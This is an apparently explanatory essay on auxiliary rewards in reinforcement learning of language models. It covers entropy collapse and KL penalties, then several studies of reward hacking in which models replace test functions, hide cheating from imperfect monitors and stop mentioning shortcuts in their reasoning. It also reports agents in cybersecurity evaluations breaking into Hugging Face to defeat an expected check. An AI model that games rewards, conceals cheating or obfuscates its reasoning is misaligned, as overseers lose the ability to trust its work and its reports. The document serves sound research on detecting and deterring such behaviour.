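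The proof also assumes a separate score for each action in each state. Mei and Osband give an example in which states share parameters and the method settles on a worse policy. But in a test with a small neural network that classified handwritten digits, the method recovered from bad starting points faster than the standard one. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove that any method that follows the softmax gradient must be sensitive to the starting point, and they replace the softmax rule itself.

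### Competition with what the agent already does well

An added reward often applies in different situations from the original one, but a single neural network has to learn both. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) studied the simplest case, in which two situations have two actions each and a different action is right in each. The network has one shared parameter that favours the same action in both situations, so learning the right action in one partly undoes what the network has learned in the other.

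Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations. Schaul and colleagues derived that J₁ changes at the rate

2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and J₂ at the same rate with the two swapped. If the agent is right 10% of the time in the first situation and 50% in the second, J₂ rises at a rate of 0.10 while J₁ falls at 0.006. The skill that is ahead grows at the expense of the other. Once the agent has mastered it, the interference stops, but by then the weaker skill may be so rare that it improves very slowly, and total reward stays flat for a long time. In tests with eight situations, agents went through several such plateaus, each lasting exponentially longer than the one before.

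The plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own network, when the agent learned from uniformly random actions, or when it learned from examples of the right action instead of rewards. An example pushes up the probability p of an action with a strength of 1 − p, while a reward of 1 does so with an average strength of p(1 − p). For an action of probability 0.001, the example's effect is 1,000 times as strong. A few demonstrations may therefore change a behaviour that a very large added reward does not.

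### How language models stop exploring

Reinforcement learning tends to create this problem by itself, because each success makes the same behaviour more likely. Researchers track it with the policy's entropy, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability of each choice. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 0.69, and one with odds of 999 to 1 has an entropy of 0.008.

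Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance over 2,400 steps came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%. A new reward added after that point acts on a model that has already lost most of its variety.

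The researchers found that performance R followed the entropy H closely:

R = −a e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, the formula gives a ceiling of b − a, which one can estimate early in the run. The curve describes runs without any measure to preserve entropy. It doesn't prove that low entropy causes the plateau, because a model that has learned all it can would also become more certain.

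Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to the covariance between how likely an action is and how good it is. Entropy drops when the model reinforces actions that were already likely, and rises when it reinforces rare ones. In their runs the good actions were mostly the likely ones, so entropy kept falling. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, also found that the tokens that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three settings that influence the process: the clipping threshold, the number of updates per batch of samples and the diversity of the training data. The pattern also appears in agents that use tools. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's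 entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring.

Reinforcement learning can make a model lose behaviour that would earn full reward. Wu and colleagues gave models up to thousands of attempts at each question before and after reinforcement learning. One trained model solved 48 questions that the original could not, but failed to solve 175 that the original could. On puzzles about counting legs, another trained model answered 28% of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 4% for the original. With 1,024 attempts at each question, the original solved 40% and the trained model 30%.

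The model may still be capable of the lost behaviour. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compared two stages of a training run on arithmetic problems with several valid solutions. Training mainly lowered the probability of the first number in an alternative solution and affected later steps much less. When the researchers inserted a minimal first step into the model's own failed attempts, the model completed a valid solution 17.6% of the time. Shorter cues without arithmetic had no effect. An alternative that the model can still complete but never begins earns no reward, although further training might bring it back.

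Whether a model learns a new behaviour can also depend on how well it performs at the start. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses tasks in which the model must choose the right operation at each step. If it chooses correctly often enough at first, training succeeds. If not, a right choice at one step rarely leads to a right answer, because the model makes mistakes at later steps. Training can then strengthen correct reasoning less than flawed reasoning that sometimes reaches the answer by chance.

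### Restoring exploration

The oldest remedy is another auxiliary reward, an entropy bonus. An action of probability p gets an extra −τ ln p, where τ sets the strength of the bonus. Unlike a fixed bonus, it grows as the action becomes rarer. With τ at 0.1, an action of probability 0.001 gets an extra 0.69, and one that is nearly certain gets almost nothing. In their early paper on convergence, Mei and colleagues proved that the bonus makes the shortfall shrink exponentially with the number of steps. But it also changes which policy is best. If two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.9 and τ is 0.1, the best policy takes the better action only 73% of the time. Mei and colleagues therefore suggest removing the bonus once the best action is the most likely, or gradually reducing it.

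Cui and colleagues found that simple entropy bonuses did not work well for language models. They instead restrict updates on the small share of tokens that lower entropy most, by leaving some out or applying a KL penalty to them. According to verl's *Recipe*, a guide to using the method in a software library, this raised average scores by 2.0% over GRPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Xu and colleagues rescale all updates so that those raising entropy and those lowering it are closer to balance.

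Timing matters for these measures too. *Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents, notes that entropy normally falls when a model is learning something useful. It therefore counts a sustained fall as collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising. When that happens, training restarts from the last version saved before the collapse, with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Going back avoids the need to revive behaviour that has almost disappeared, and waiting to strengthen the bonus avoids disturbing early learning.

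A more direct way is to make the model try the alternatives. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026), another language model lists several solution methods for each training problem. The model being trained then writes a separate group of answers starting from each method, so it tries even methods it would never choose. An extra term in training keeps any one method from being favoured far more than the others. Accuracy rose by up to 13.4 percentage points over strong baselines on mathematics, science and programming tests. This approach needs a person or model to name the alternatives in advance, which is easy for a designer who wants to replace a known bad habit with a known good one.

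Training on examples avoids the sampling problem. Wu and colleagues trained one model on the same problems in two ways, by imitating worked solutions and by reinforcement learning. Imitation kept or increased the number of questions the model could solve within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On one benchmark, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved more questions with a single attempt (40.8%, against 36.0% for imitation) but fewer with 256 attempts (55.1%, against 66.9%).

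### The price of leaving the reference policy

A KL penalty can hold an established behaviour in place even if the agent samples every alternative often. If π₀ is the reference policy and β the weight of the penalty, the agent maximises

average of R(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

over the answers y that it writes, where R now includes any added reward. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can gain nothing, so R(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] must be the same for every answer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this with a Lagrange multiplier. Rearranging gives

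π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. The entropy bonus gives the same formula, with τ in place of β and a reference that gives every answer the same probability.

Now suppose there are two behaviours, and the new one has a probability of p under the reference. If it earns Δ more than the old one, its odds under the best policy are p/(1 − p) × e^(Δ/β). They reach 1, meaning a probability of one half, when

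Δ = β ln((1 − p)/p)

| Probability under the reference | Lead needed for one half (β = 0.05) | Lead needed for 99% (β = 0.05) | Average attempts until the first sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1,000,000 |

The reward lead needed to make a rare behaviour common grows only logarithmically with its rarity. If the behaviour's initial probability is one in a million instead of 0.001, the lead needed to raise it to one half only doubles, but the wait for the first sample is 1,000 times as long. A bonus of 0.69 is a modest incentive when a correct answer earns 1, but it has no effect on an agent that never tries the behaviour.

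The added reward has to cover the break-even amount plus the lead that the new behaviour needs. In the coding example, honest work earns 0.7 less than deleting the test. If the reference policy works honestly once in 1,000 attempts and β is 0.05, the penalty for deletion has to be about 1.05 before the best policy is honest half the time (assuming the agent can't influence whether an honest attempt passes). If β were 1, the lead alone would have to be 6.9, so the penalty would have to be 7.6. A stronger reward or a smaller β can solve this problem, but neither makes an untried action appear in the samples.

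The KL penalty works against deleting tests if the reference policy is the model from before the agent learned to do so, but it protects the habit if the reference is the model that already deletes them. Some developers periodically reset the reference to the current policy, as in the training of the main model that Wu and colleagues studied. Each reset lets the reward multiply the odds again. With β at 0.05, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies a behaviour's odds by e², or about 7.4, in each round. If every round reached its best policy, a behaviour that started at 0.1% would be at 29% after three rounds and 75% after four.

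The formula also limits what a KL penalty can preserve. When two behaviours earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference policy, so a rare correct answer remains rare next to a common one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that with equal rewards or a weak penalty, the best policy itself tends to concentrate on few answers. Huang and colleagues proved that the best strategy gets almost all the probability once its lead over the second-best is large enough relative to β. For example, if two strategies start out equally likely and β is 0.05, a lead of 0.35 gives the better one 99.9% of the probability.

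*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds something similar for training with an unreliable checker. Without a KL penalty, the share of bad answers goes to either 0 or 100%, depending on whether the checker favours right or wrong answers overall. Any penalty keeps the share below 100%, but if the penalty is very weak, the share can get arbitrarily close. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to concentrate on few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. The paper divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that the agent produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This would preserve a rare behaviour, but also the old one. With rewards of 3 and 1, the agent would still choose the worse outcome a quarter of the time.

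Many recent training runs have no KL penalty. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits it because other work found its effect on reasoning tasks negligible or harmful, and Cui and colleagues set it to zero by default. In such runs, if an added reward fails to change the agent's behaviour, the cause is more likely to be too few samples.

### When reward overwhelms the KL penalty

But an added reward can also be so large that the KL penalty hardly restrains it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards that equal an answer's true usefulness plus an error, and proves that the outcome depends on how often the reference policy produces answers with extremely high rewards.

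A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential. If the rewards of the reference policy's answers are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward, some policy exceeds it with a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. One can construct such a policy by raising the total probability of answers with rewards above t to c/t. This adds about c to the average reward, for any t. If those answers had a total probability of q before, the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) ln(c/(tq)).

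Suppose answers with rewards above t have a probability of 1/t², and c is 10. With t at 1,000, the new policy gives those answers a probability of 1%, and the divergence is about 0.09. Raising t to 1,000,000 lowers that probability to one in 100,000 and the divergence to about 0.00016. The average reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. If the original probability were e^(−t) instead of 1/t², the divergence needed for the same gain would stay close to 10 as t grew.

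A policy of this kind behaves like the reference almost all the time and very rarely produces an answer with an enormous reward. If those rewards come from errors, the policy is on average no more useful than the reference, even though its measured reward can be arbitrarily high. An added reward can therefore outweigh everything else in the total while barely changing the agent's usual behaviour.

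The result is more favourable when the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues proved that if error and true usefulness are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty enough makes the best policy arbitrarily useful. They acknowledge that in practice errors are probably not independent of usefulness.

To see which case applies, the researchers examined two open reward models, programs that score answers in place of human raters. The scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, and the sequence was so improbable that the KL divergence would have been 13.35. The researchers expect some future rewards could be heavy-tailed,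 since heavy tails are common in the real world.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. To learn one, an agent would first have to sample the extreme answers, and the most extreme are the rarest. A designer can also prevent the problem by capping the reward. A bonus between 0 and 1 cannot raise the average by more than 1, but a bonus for profit or for points in a game may have no such limit.

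### When the reward and the model disagree

The incentive formula implies that a reward must be largest where it favours answers to which the model assigns low probability. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) uses this disagreement between a capable base model and a proxy reward, a learned and possibly biased substitute for human judgment, to find places where the reward may be wrong. For each answer, the method calculates how many standard deviations the reward and the log-probability each lie above their averages for that prompt, then subtracts the second number from the first to get a conflict score. An answer whose reward is two standard deviations above average and whose log-probability is two below has a conflict score of 4. A second measure compares how the model and the reward rank a set of answers to the same prompt.

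One test of this used safety training in which the base model and the reward model had each been trained on only some kinds of harmful request. Some conflicts between the two models were useful corrections. For example, the reward model penalised an answer about human trafficking that the base model gave readily, because only the reward model had been trained on that kind of harm. But the reward model also made errors, such as giving a high reward to an answer that explained how to dump toxic chemicals unnoticed. The base model was unlikely to give that answer, although neither model had learned to recognise that kind of harm. A larger weight on the reward would have strengthened both the corrections and the errors.

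The conflict score does not distinguish these cases, so the method sends the answers with the highest scores to people, up to a fixed limit. It then retrains the reward model on their judgments before using it to train the language model. On two alignment tasks, feedback on a small number of these answers improved the results, even when the original reward was biased.

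## Can a penalty outweigh a reward that pays for cheating?

A penalty for cheating applies only to the cheating that a monitor detects. The coding agent's break-even penalty of 0.7 holds for a monitor that flags every deleted test and never flags honest work. Real monitors miss some cheating and flag some honest work, and both mistakes raise the penalty the designer needs.

Suppose cheating always earns the task reward G, and the monitor flags it with probability d. Honest work earns G with probability h, and the monitor wrongly flags it with probability f. Every flag costs the agent a penalty P. On average, cheating then earns G − dP and honest work earns hG − fP, so honest work earns more when

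P > (1 − h)G / (d − f)

The numerator is the task reward the agent gives up by working honestly, and the denominator is how much more often the monitor flags cheating than honest work. With G = 1, h = 0.2, d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the penalty must exceed 0.8/0.4 = 2, or twice the reward for the task. If the monitor made no mistakes, any penalty above 0.8 would be enough.

| Chance that the monitor flags cheating | Break-even penalty if honest work never succeeds | If it succeeds 20% of the time | If it succeeds 70% of the time |
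|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| 10% | none | none | none |

The table assumes a task reward of 1 and a monitor that wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. In the last row, the monitor flags cheating and honest attempts equally often, so a larger penalty reduces the expected reward for both by the same amount, and no finite penalty helps. If the monitor flagged cheating less often than honest work, raising the penalty would favour cheating.

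Economists have long used a similar calculation for crime. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, start from Gary Becker's 1968 result that inspections can be rare if the sanction is large enough. If a developer audits 1% of attempts, and an audit always detects cheating and never flags honest work, the penalty in the 20% case has to exceed 80. A court could seldom collect a fine that large, because people have limited wealth, but a developer can write any number into a reward. Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance which attempts the developer will audit.

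Depending on the training method, a rare, large penalty may still fail to discourage cheating, even if it makes cheating worse on average. For example, a GRPO group might contain four cheating attempts and four honest failures at a problem the model cannot solve. With 1% audits and a penalty of 200, the average reward is 1 − 2 = −1 for cheating and 0 for an honest failure. But about 96% of such groups contain no audited cheat, and in those the advantages of the four cheats total +4. In a group with one audited cheat, dividing by the standard deviation limits their total to about −1.5, even with a penalty of 2,000. On average, training therefore makes cheating more likely. Without the division, the average update would favour honesty, but only because of a few enormous updates.

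### When the agent can hide the cheating

The inequality treats d as a fixed property of the monitor, but an agent may be able to cheat in ways the monitor is less likely to catch. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. When violations earn more reward than compliance, even after penalties, training can favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles to get round instead of as evidence of what the designer wants. More training can then make the agent less safe, because it gets better at evading the monitor.

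Suppose the coding agent can cheat openly or hide its cheating. The monitor flags open cheating 90% of the time and hidden cheating 30% of the time, but hiding it reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. Honest work succeeds 20% of the time, and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of it.

| Penalty | Open cheating | Hidden cheating | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
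| 2 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Without a penalty, hiding cheating wastes effort. Hidden cheating becomes the best choice once the penalty passes about 0.17 and remains so until the penalty reaches 3.5. A designer who considered only open cheating would calculate that any penalty above 1 makes honest work the best choice. If the designer then set the penalty at 2 to be safe, the agent would hide its cheating instead of working honestly, and the share of cheating that gets flagged would fall from 90% to 30%.

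*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a simple model of reinforcement learning. On tasks that the agent is confident it can solve, a penalty can restore honest effort. In the example above, if honest work succeeded 90% of the time, it would be the best choice at any penalty above 0.125, and hidden cheating would never be the best choice. On tasks where the agent is less confident, hidden cheating replaces open cheating whenever hiding reduces the reward by less than the penalty it avoids and hidden cheating still yields more reward than honest work.

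Cheating is hardest to deter on tasks that the agent cannot solve. Hochberg finds that if cheating and hiding it both take little effort on these tasks, deterrence requires near-certain detection. For example, if the penalty equals the task reward, a cheat that the monitor flags 80% of the time still earns 20% of the task reward on average, while honest work earns nothing.

Hochberg's two alternatives are to withdraw the reward for cheating or to reward the agent for reporting honestly that it can't solve the task. Neither always favours concealment, whereas a penalty alone can. In the example, if honest work never succeeds, the penalty has to exceed 4.5 to deter hidden cheating. A reward of 0.5 for an honest report, which the monitor would also wrongly flag 10% of the time, lowers this to 2. As with any reward for abstaining, the agent would then also do better to report failure on tasks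 it has less than a 50% chance of solving.

Gans and Holden likewise argue that when an agent can erase the evidence, deterring it requires making the violation less profitable, for instance by giving credit for stopping, or making concealment harder. They apply this argument to a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed. A published description of the benchmark had led them to expect a check on how they had found those answers, and they kept attacking to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader made no such check.

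### A small model learns to cheat

*Steering RL Training* (2025) tested penalties on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, using medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. The model earned a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for presenting its code correctly. A loophole in the training environment let the model's code replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt named this function but didn't mention that the model could replace it.

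Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a penalty, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, these models cheated on about 79% of test problems, and on another 14% they solved the problem but also replaced the function. Models trained without the loophole almost never did either.

The researchers then subtracted 3 from the reward for every answer that a monitor flagged as cheating, so a flagged cheat earned only the 0.5 for presentation. With a perfect monitor, cheating stayed at about 0%, and the models became slightly better at programming than models trained without the loophole. The researchers were surprised by this and could not explain it.

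Less accurate monitors gave uneven results. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time and made mistakes at random, cheating averaged 15% over three runs because the model learned to cheat in one of them. In every other run with a penalty, cheating stayed at or below 20%, even with less accurate monitors. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only 80% of the time during training but kept cheating at 0%. Three runs per setting are too few to rank the monitors, and the study found no significant relationship between accuracy and the amount of cheating.

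The inequality helps explain the failed run. The random 90% monitor flags 90% of cheats and 10% of honest attempts, and Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of the training problems at the start. The break-even penalty was therefore (1 − 0.2) × 3 / (0.9 − 0.1) = 3, which is the penalty the researchers used. GRPO also compares answers to the same problem, so a penalty that breaks even on average is too small for harder problems. On a problem the model never solves, the break-even penalty is 3.75.

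*Steering RL Training* makes a similar calculation. Nine cheats in ten earned 0.5 and the tenth earned 3.5, for an average of 0.8, while a wrong answer usually earned 0.5. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1. The researchers did not simply recommend the larger penalty, because it also does more harm when it falls on honest answers.

That harm was already visible at the smaller penalty. Models trained with less accurate monitors solved fewer problems, with a correlation of 0.75 between monitor accuracy and problems solved. The worst case was with Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, as the judge. It caught most of the cheating, but its overall accuracy during training was only about 50%, and the models trained with it learned significantly less programming. When the judge wrongly flags a good solution, GRPO trains the model away from everything in that solution.

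Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them gave solve rates about 2.3 percentage points higher at the same monitor accuracy, but it prevented cheating less reliably. Cheating rose above 20% in four of those runs, compared with one run that used penalties. Even with a perfect monitor, cheating rose slowly to 0.9%, because the models kept replacing the test function in otherwise correct answers and nothing discouraged this. A workshop paper from the same project, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), added a medical task and found that its best methods performed about as well as training without a loophole.

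### Real monitors and larger penalties

The results looked less encouraging in a longer study. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran the coding task ten times per setting for 400 steps. They used a probe trained on other kinds of data and a language-model judge whose instructions did not mention the loophole, because a developer would rarely know the loophole in advance. With either monitor and an ordinary penalty, the agent still learned to cheat in most runs.

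Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The simulated mistakes were random, so the model had no pattern to learn. The real monitors made the same mistakes repeatedly, and training reinforced the kinds of answer they missed. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used for the penalty fell by 43%. Three other judges not used in training also became 30% to 34% less accurate on the same answers, so a second monitor of the same general kind may not reveal the problem.

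Wong and colleagues also tested penalties of half, one and two times the reward for a correct answer. The smallest penalty did nothing to prevent cheating, and the models did not need to evade the monitor because cheating earned enough reward even with an occasional penalty. Larger penalties and more sensitive monitors suppressed cheating more, but in the probe runs the models' internal activity also shifted further in ways that lowered the probe's score.

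At its largest, the penalty had twice the weight of the correctness reward. When a penalty of this size rose in proportion to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with models that gave only wrong answers, because they had learned that this kept the score low. In those runs, the penalty outweighed both the reward for cheating and the reward for solving problems.

The choice of monitor can matter more than the penalty's weight. Jiang and colleagues continued training their coding agents with a penalty weight of 1, using either their own monitor or one that relied on the model's self-reports. Both monitors were fitted on the same labels. Between steps 260 and 360, agents trained with the team's monitor cheated in 0.0% of attempts and passed honestly in 21.3%. Agents trained with the self-report monitor cheated in 50.9% and passed honestly in 12.5%. At a weight of 0.5, the team's monitor gave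 worse results than the self-report monitor.

Wong and colleagues compared four judges that were about equally accurate before training. The more capable judges lost less accuracy during training, so a judge's accuracy beforehand was a poor guide to its accuracy later. The model trained with the most capable judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with the standard judge.

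Easier problems also reduced cheating, as the inequality suggests, because honest work succeeds more often on them. Without a monitor, cheating took hold in 100% of runs when the model could initially solve 20% of the training problems. When it could initially solve 49%, cheating took hold in 60% of runs and started about 70 steps later.

The researchers then combined easier problems and more sensitive monitors with either a stronger judge or, for probes, discarding flagged answers. They tested this on a medical task where the patient suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. Agreeing with the doctor's reference answer earned 1, and agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned 0.5. A model that always agrees with the patient averages 0.75, so answering independently earns more only if the model is right more than about three-quarters of the time. The combined changes lowered the rate of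 flattery by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the incentive, with little or no loss of correct answers.

On a third task, writing biographies, the reward for detail encouraged the model to invent facts. The improved judge lowered this by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe by only 9. Wong and colleagues caution that no method removed cheating completely without some loss of performance, and that all their results come from one small model.

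### Cheating that the monitor never sees

A monitor may also miss some kinds of cheating. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, set up such a case using a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returned both a solution and the program that checked it, and earned the reward if the two agreed, so it could cheat in several ways. The researchers made the monitor perfect at detecting one kind of cheating and unable to detect the rest.

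They trained Qwen3-8B, which initially cheated in 4.7% of attempts. Without a penalty, it learned to cheat visibly in most attempts. With a penalty, visible cheating disappeared, but cheating that the monitor never flagged settled at about 26% of attempts. The result was similar at every penalty size they tried. For unseen cheating, d and f are both zero, so the inequality has no solution. A developer relying on the monitor might have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

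The unseen kind of cheating had not spread in the runs without a penalty, plausibly because a model already earning full reward from the visible kind gained nothing by switching. The penalty removed the visible kind, which gave the unseen kind an advantage over honest attempts that failed.

Ward and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT, which leaves the task reward unchanged. It uses the monitor to decide which part of the network learns from each attempt, a technique known as gradient routing. Before training, the developer adds two sets of new neurons to the model. If the monitor flags an attempt, only the second set learns from it, and its update is doubled. Both sets learn from all other attempts. After training, the developer deletes the second set, which ideally removes whatever the model learned about cheating. Since a flag never lowers the reward, the model gains no reward by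 evading the monitor.

The model also trains with only the first set active, on ordinary programming problems that offer no way to cheat, because that set will eventually have to work alone.

With both sets active, the model used the visible kind of cheating in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the second set, it cheated in 1.6%. On a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible, it solved roughly 16 percentage points more than it had before training. When the researchers let both sets learn from everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated in roughly 22% of attempts, so the deletion alone does not explain the result.

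In this puzzle, unseen cheating may have stayed rare because visible cheating went unpunished and already earned the full reward. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in some of six toy tasks with a much smaller model, unseen cheating occurred throughout training but largely disappeared after the deletion. Ward and colleagues suggest that the second set may absorb what the different kinds of cheating have in common, but they call their evidence for this weak.

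GRAFT often leaves the model less skilled at the intended task than a penalty does. Some useful skill can end up in the neurons that the developer deletes. More seriously, an unpenalised model may come to cheat every time and so produce no honest attempts to learn from. Ward and colleagues constructed a sorting task where this happened, and a penalty on the visible cheating worked slightly better than GRAFT because it gave the model some incentive to practise sorting. Without the separate practice, performance fell to nearly zero in two of the toy tasks and below the untrained model's level in a third.

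The comparison also favours GRAFT because Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties produce undetected cheating. They did not measure how often this happens in ordinary training. Their monitors followed simple rules, whereas a real developer would probably use a language model. They note that a developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

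### Penalties that change during training

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary of the same research, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that a monitor that is useful early in training may fail to detect cheating later. One response is to update the monitor as the model changes. The constraint multipliers described earlier adjust the size of a penalty but not which behaviour it applies to, and here the designer needs to adjust both.

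Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automate this with a method called Dynalize. They study tasks such as counselling and fiction, where no program can check whether an answer is right, so the original reward comes from a reward model trained on people's preferences. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers together with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage and writes a description of at most one new habit to penalise. A smaller language model then checks every answer against the current list. The reward becomes

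reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalised habits in the answer

If no sampled answer at a step shows a listed habit, Dynalize removes that habit from the list, so the penalties change as the model's behavior changes.

Baldo and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on each task, with and without the penalties, and measured quality on separate benchmarks.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, late in training | Fiction, best | Fiction, late in training |
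|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. Adding penalties led to a lower final score from the reward model but higher benchmark scores than the unpenalised run reached even at its best point, so stopping that run early would still have produced a worse model.

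A single instance of a habit was often harmless. In the counselling runs without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The fiction model put the word "galactic" into almost every story, whatever the prompt. Dynalize found 20 habits in the counselling task, and some of the rarer ones disappeared within a few steps of being penalised. The most common ones declined sharply but persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed on the list.

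The opening "Okay" also shows a limit of the method. It spread just as fast under Dynalize until the list contained a penalty that explicitly covered it, and penalties on other habits did not restrain it. Cheating would also go unrestrained if the language model reading the answers did not recognise it. The researchers tested Dynalize on habits of style and conversation that are visible in the text, not on a model with a reason to hide what it was doing.

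### When the penalty reaches the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning can reveal cheating that its answer does not. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models on coding tasks. A monitor that read the reasoning could be far more effective than one that saw only the actions and final output. A weaker model could also monitor a stronger one, as GPT-4o did with o3-mini.

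If developers turn such a monitor into a penalty, a model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. In the second case, it keeps the task reward and loses almost nothing by hiding. Baker and colleagues found that a limited amount of training against the monitor produced better behaved and more capable agents. With more of this training, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed their intent in their reasoning. The researchers therefore suggest that developers may have to avoid training against the reasoning, and accept somewhat worse performance or behaviour, to keep it informative.

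Google ran into the same problem when a training run mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who measured shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have seen only the fall and thought the penalty had worked. Google cites the run as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

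Exempting the reasoning from the penalty may not fully protect it. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training on one can change the other. Baldo and colleagues found that habits the reward model encouraged in the answers spread to the reasoning, although the reward model never scored the reasoning. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that penalties based only on a model's output can make its reasoning less revealing. Baum argues that reward can favour self-serving reasoning even when nobody evaluates the reasoning directly, because when a line of thought leads to a rewarded violation, training reinforces both.

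In December 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a different use of an added reward, which they called confessions. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions, including any shortcuts it took. A judge scores the report only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer. In OpenAI's tests, the model often admitted faults that its answer had concealed, and this training made the reports modestly more honest.

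The separation changes the incentive to hide cheating. Suppose a successful cheat earns 1 and an honest report earns 0.5. A model that cheats and admits it gets 1.5. If it denies cheating, it gets 1.5 if the judge accepts the denial and 1 otherwise, so lying never earns more than admitting it. If an admission also triggered a penalty of 2, admitting would leave the model with −0.5, and it would do better to deny the cheat.

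But this arrangement doesn't discourage the cheating itself. Honest work with a 20% chance of success, followed by an honest report, earns only 0.7 on average. A developer can use the confessions to find loopholes and close them before the next training run. Reducing the reward for answers where the model confesses to cheating would give it a reason to lie again.

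## Does the new behaviour last, and does it carry over to other situations?

A developer may drop an added reward partway through training, or apply it only to tasks that have a monitor. It therefore matters whether the old behaviour comes back once the added reward stops, and whether the new behaviour also appears in situations where that reward was never applied.

### After the added reward stops

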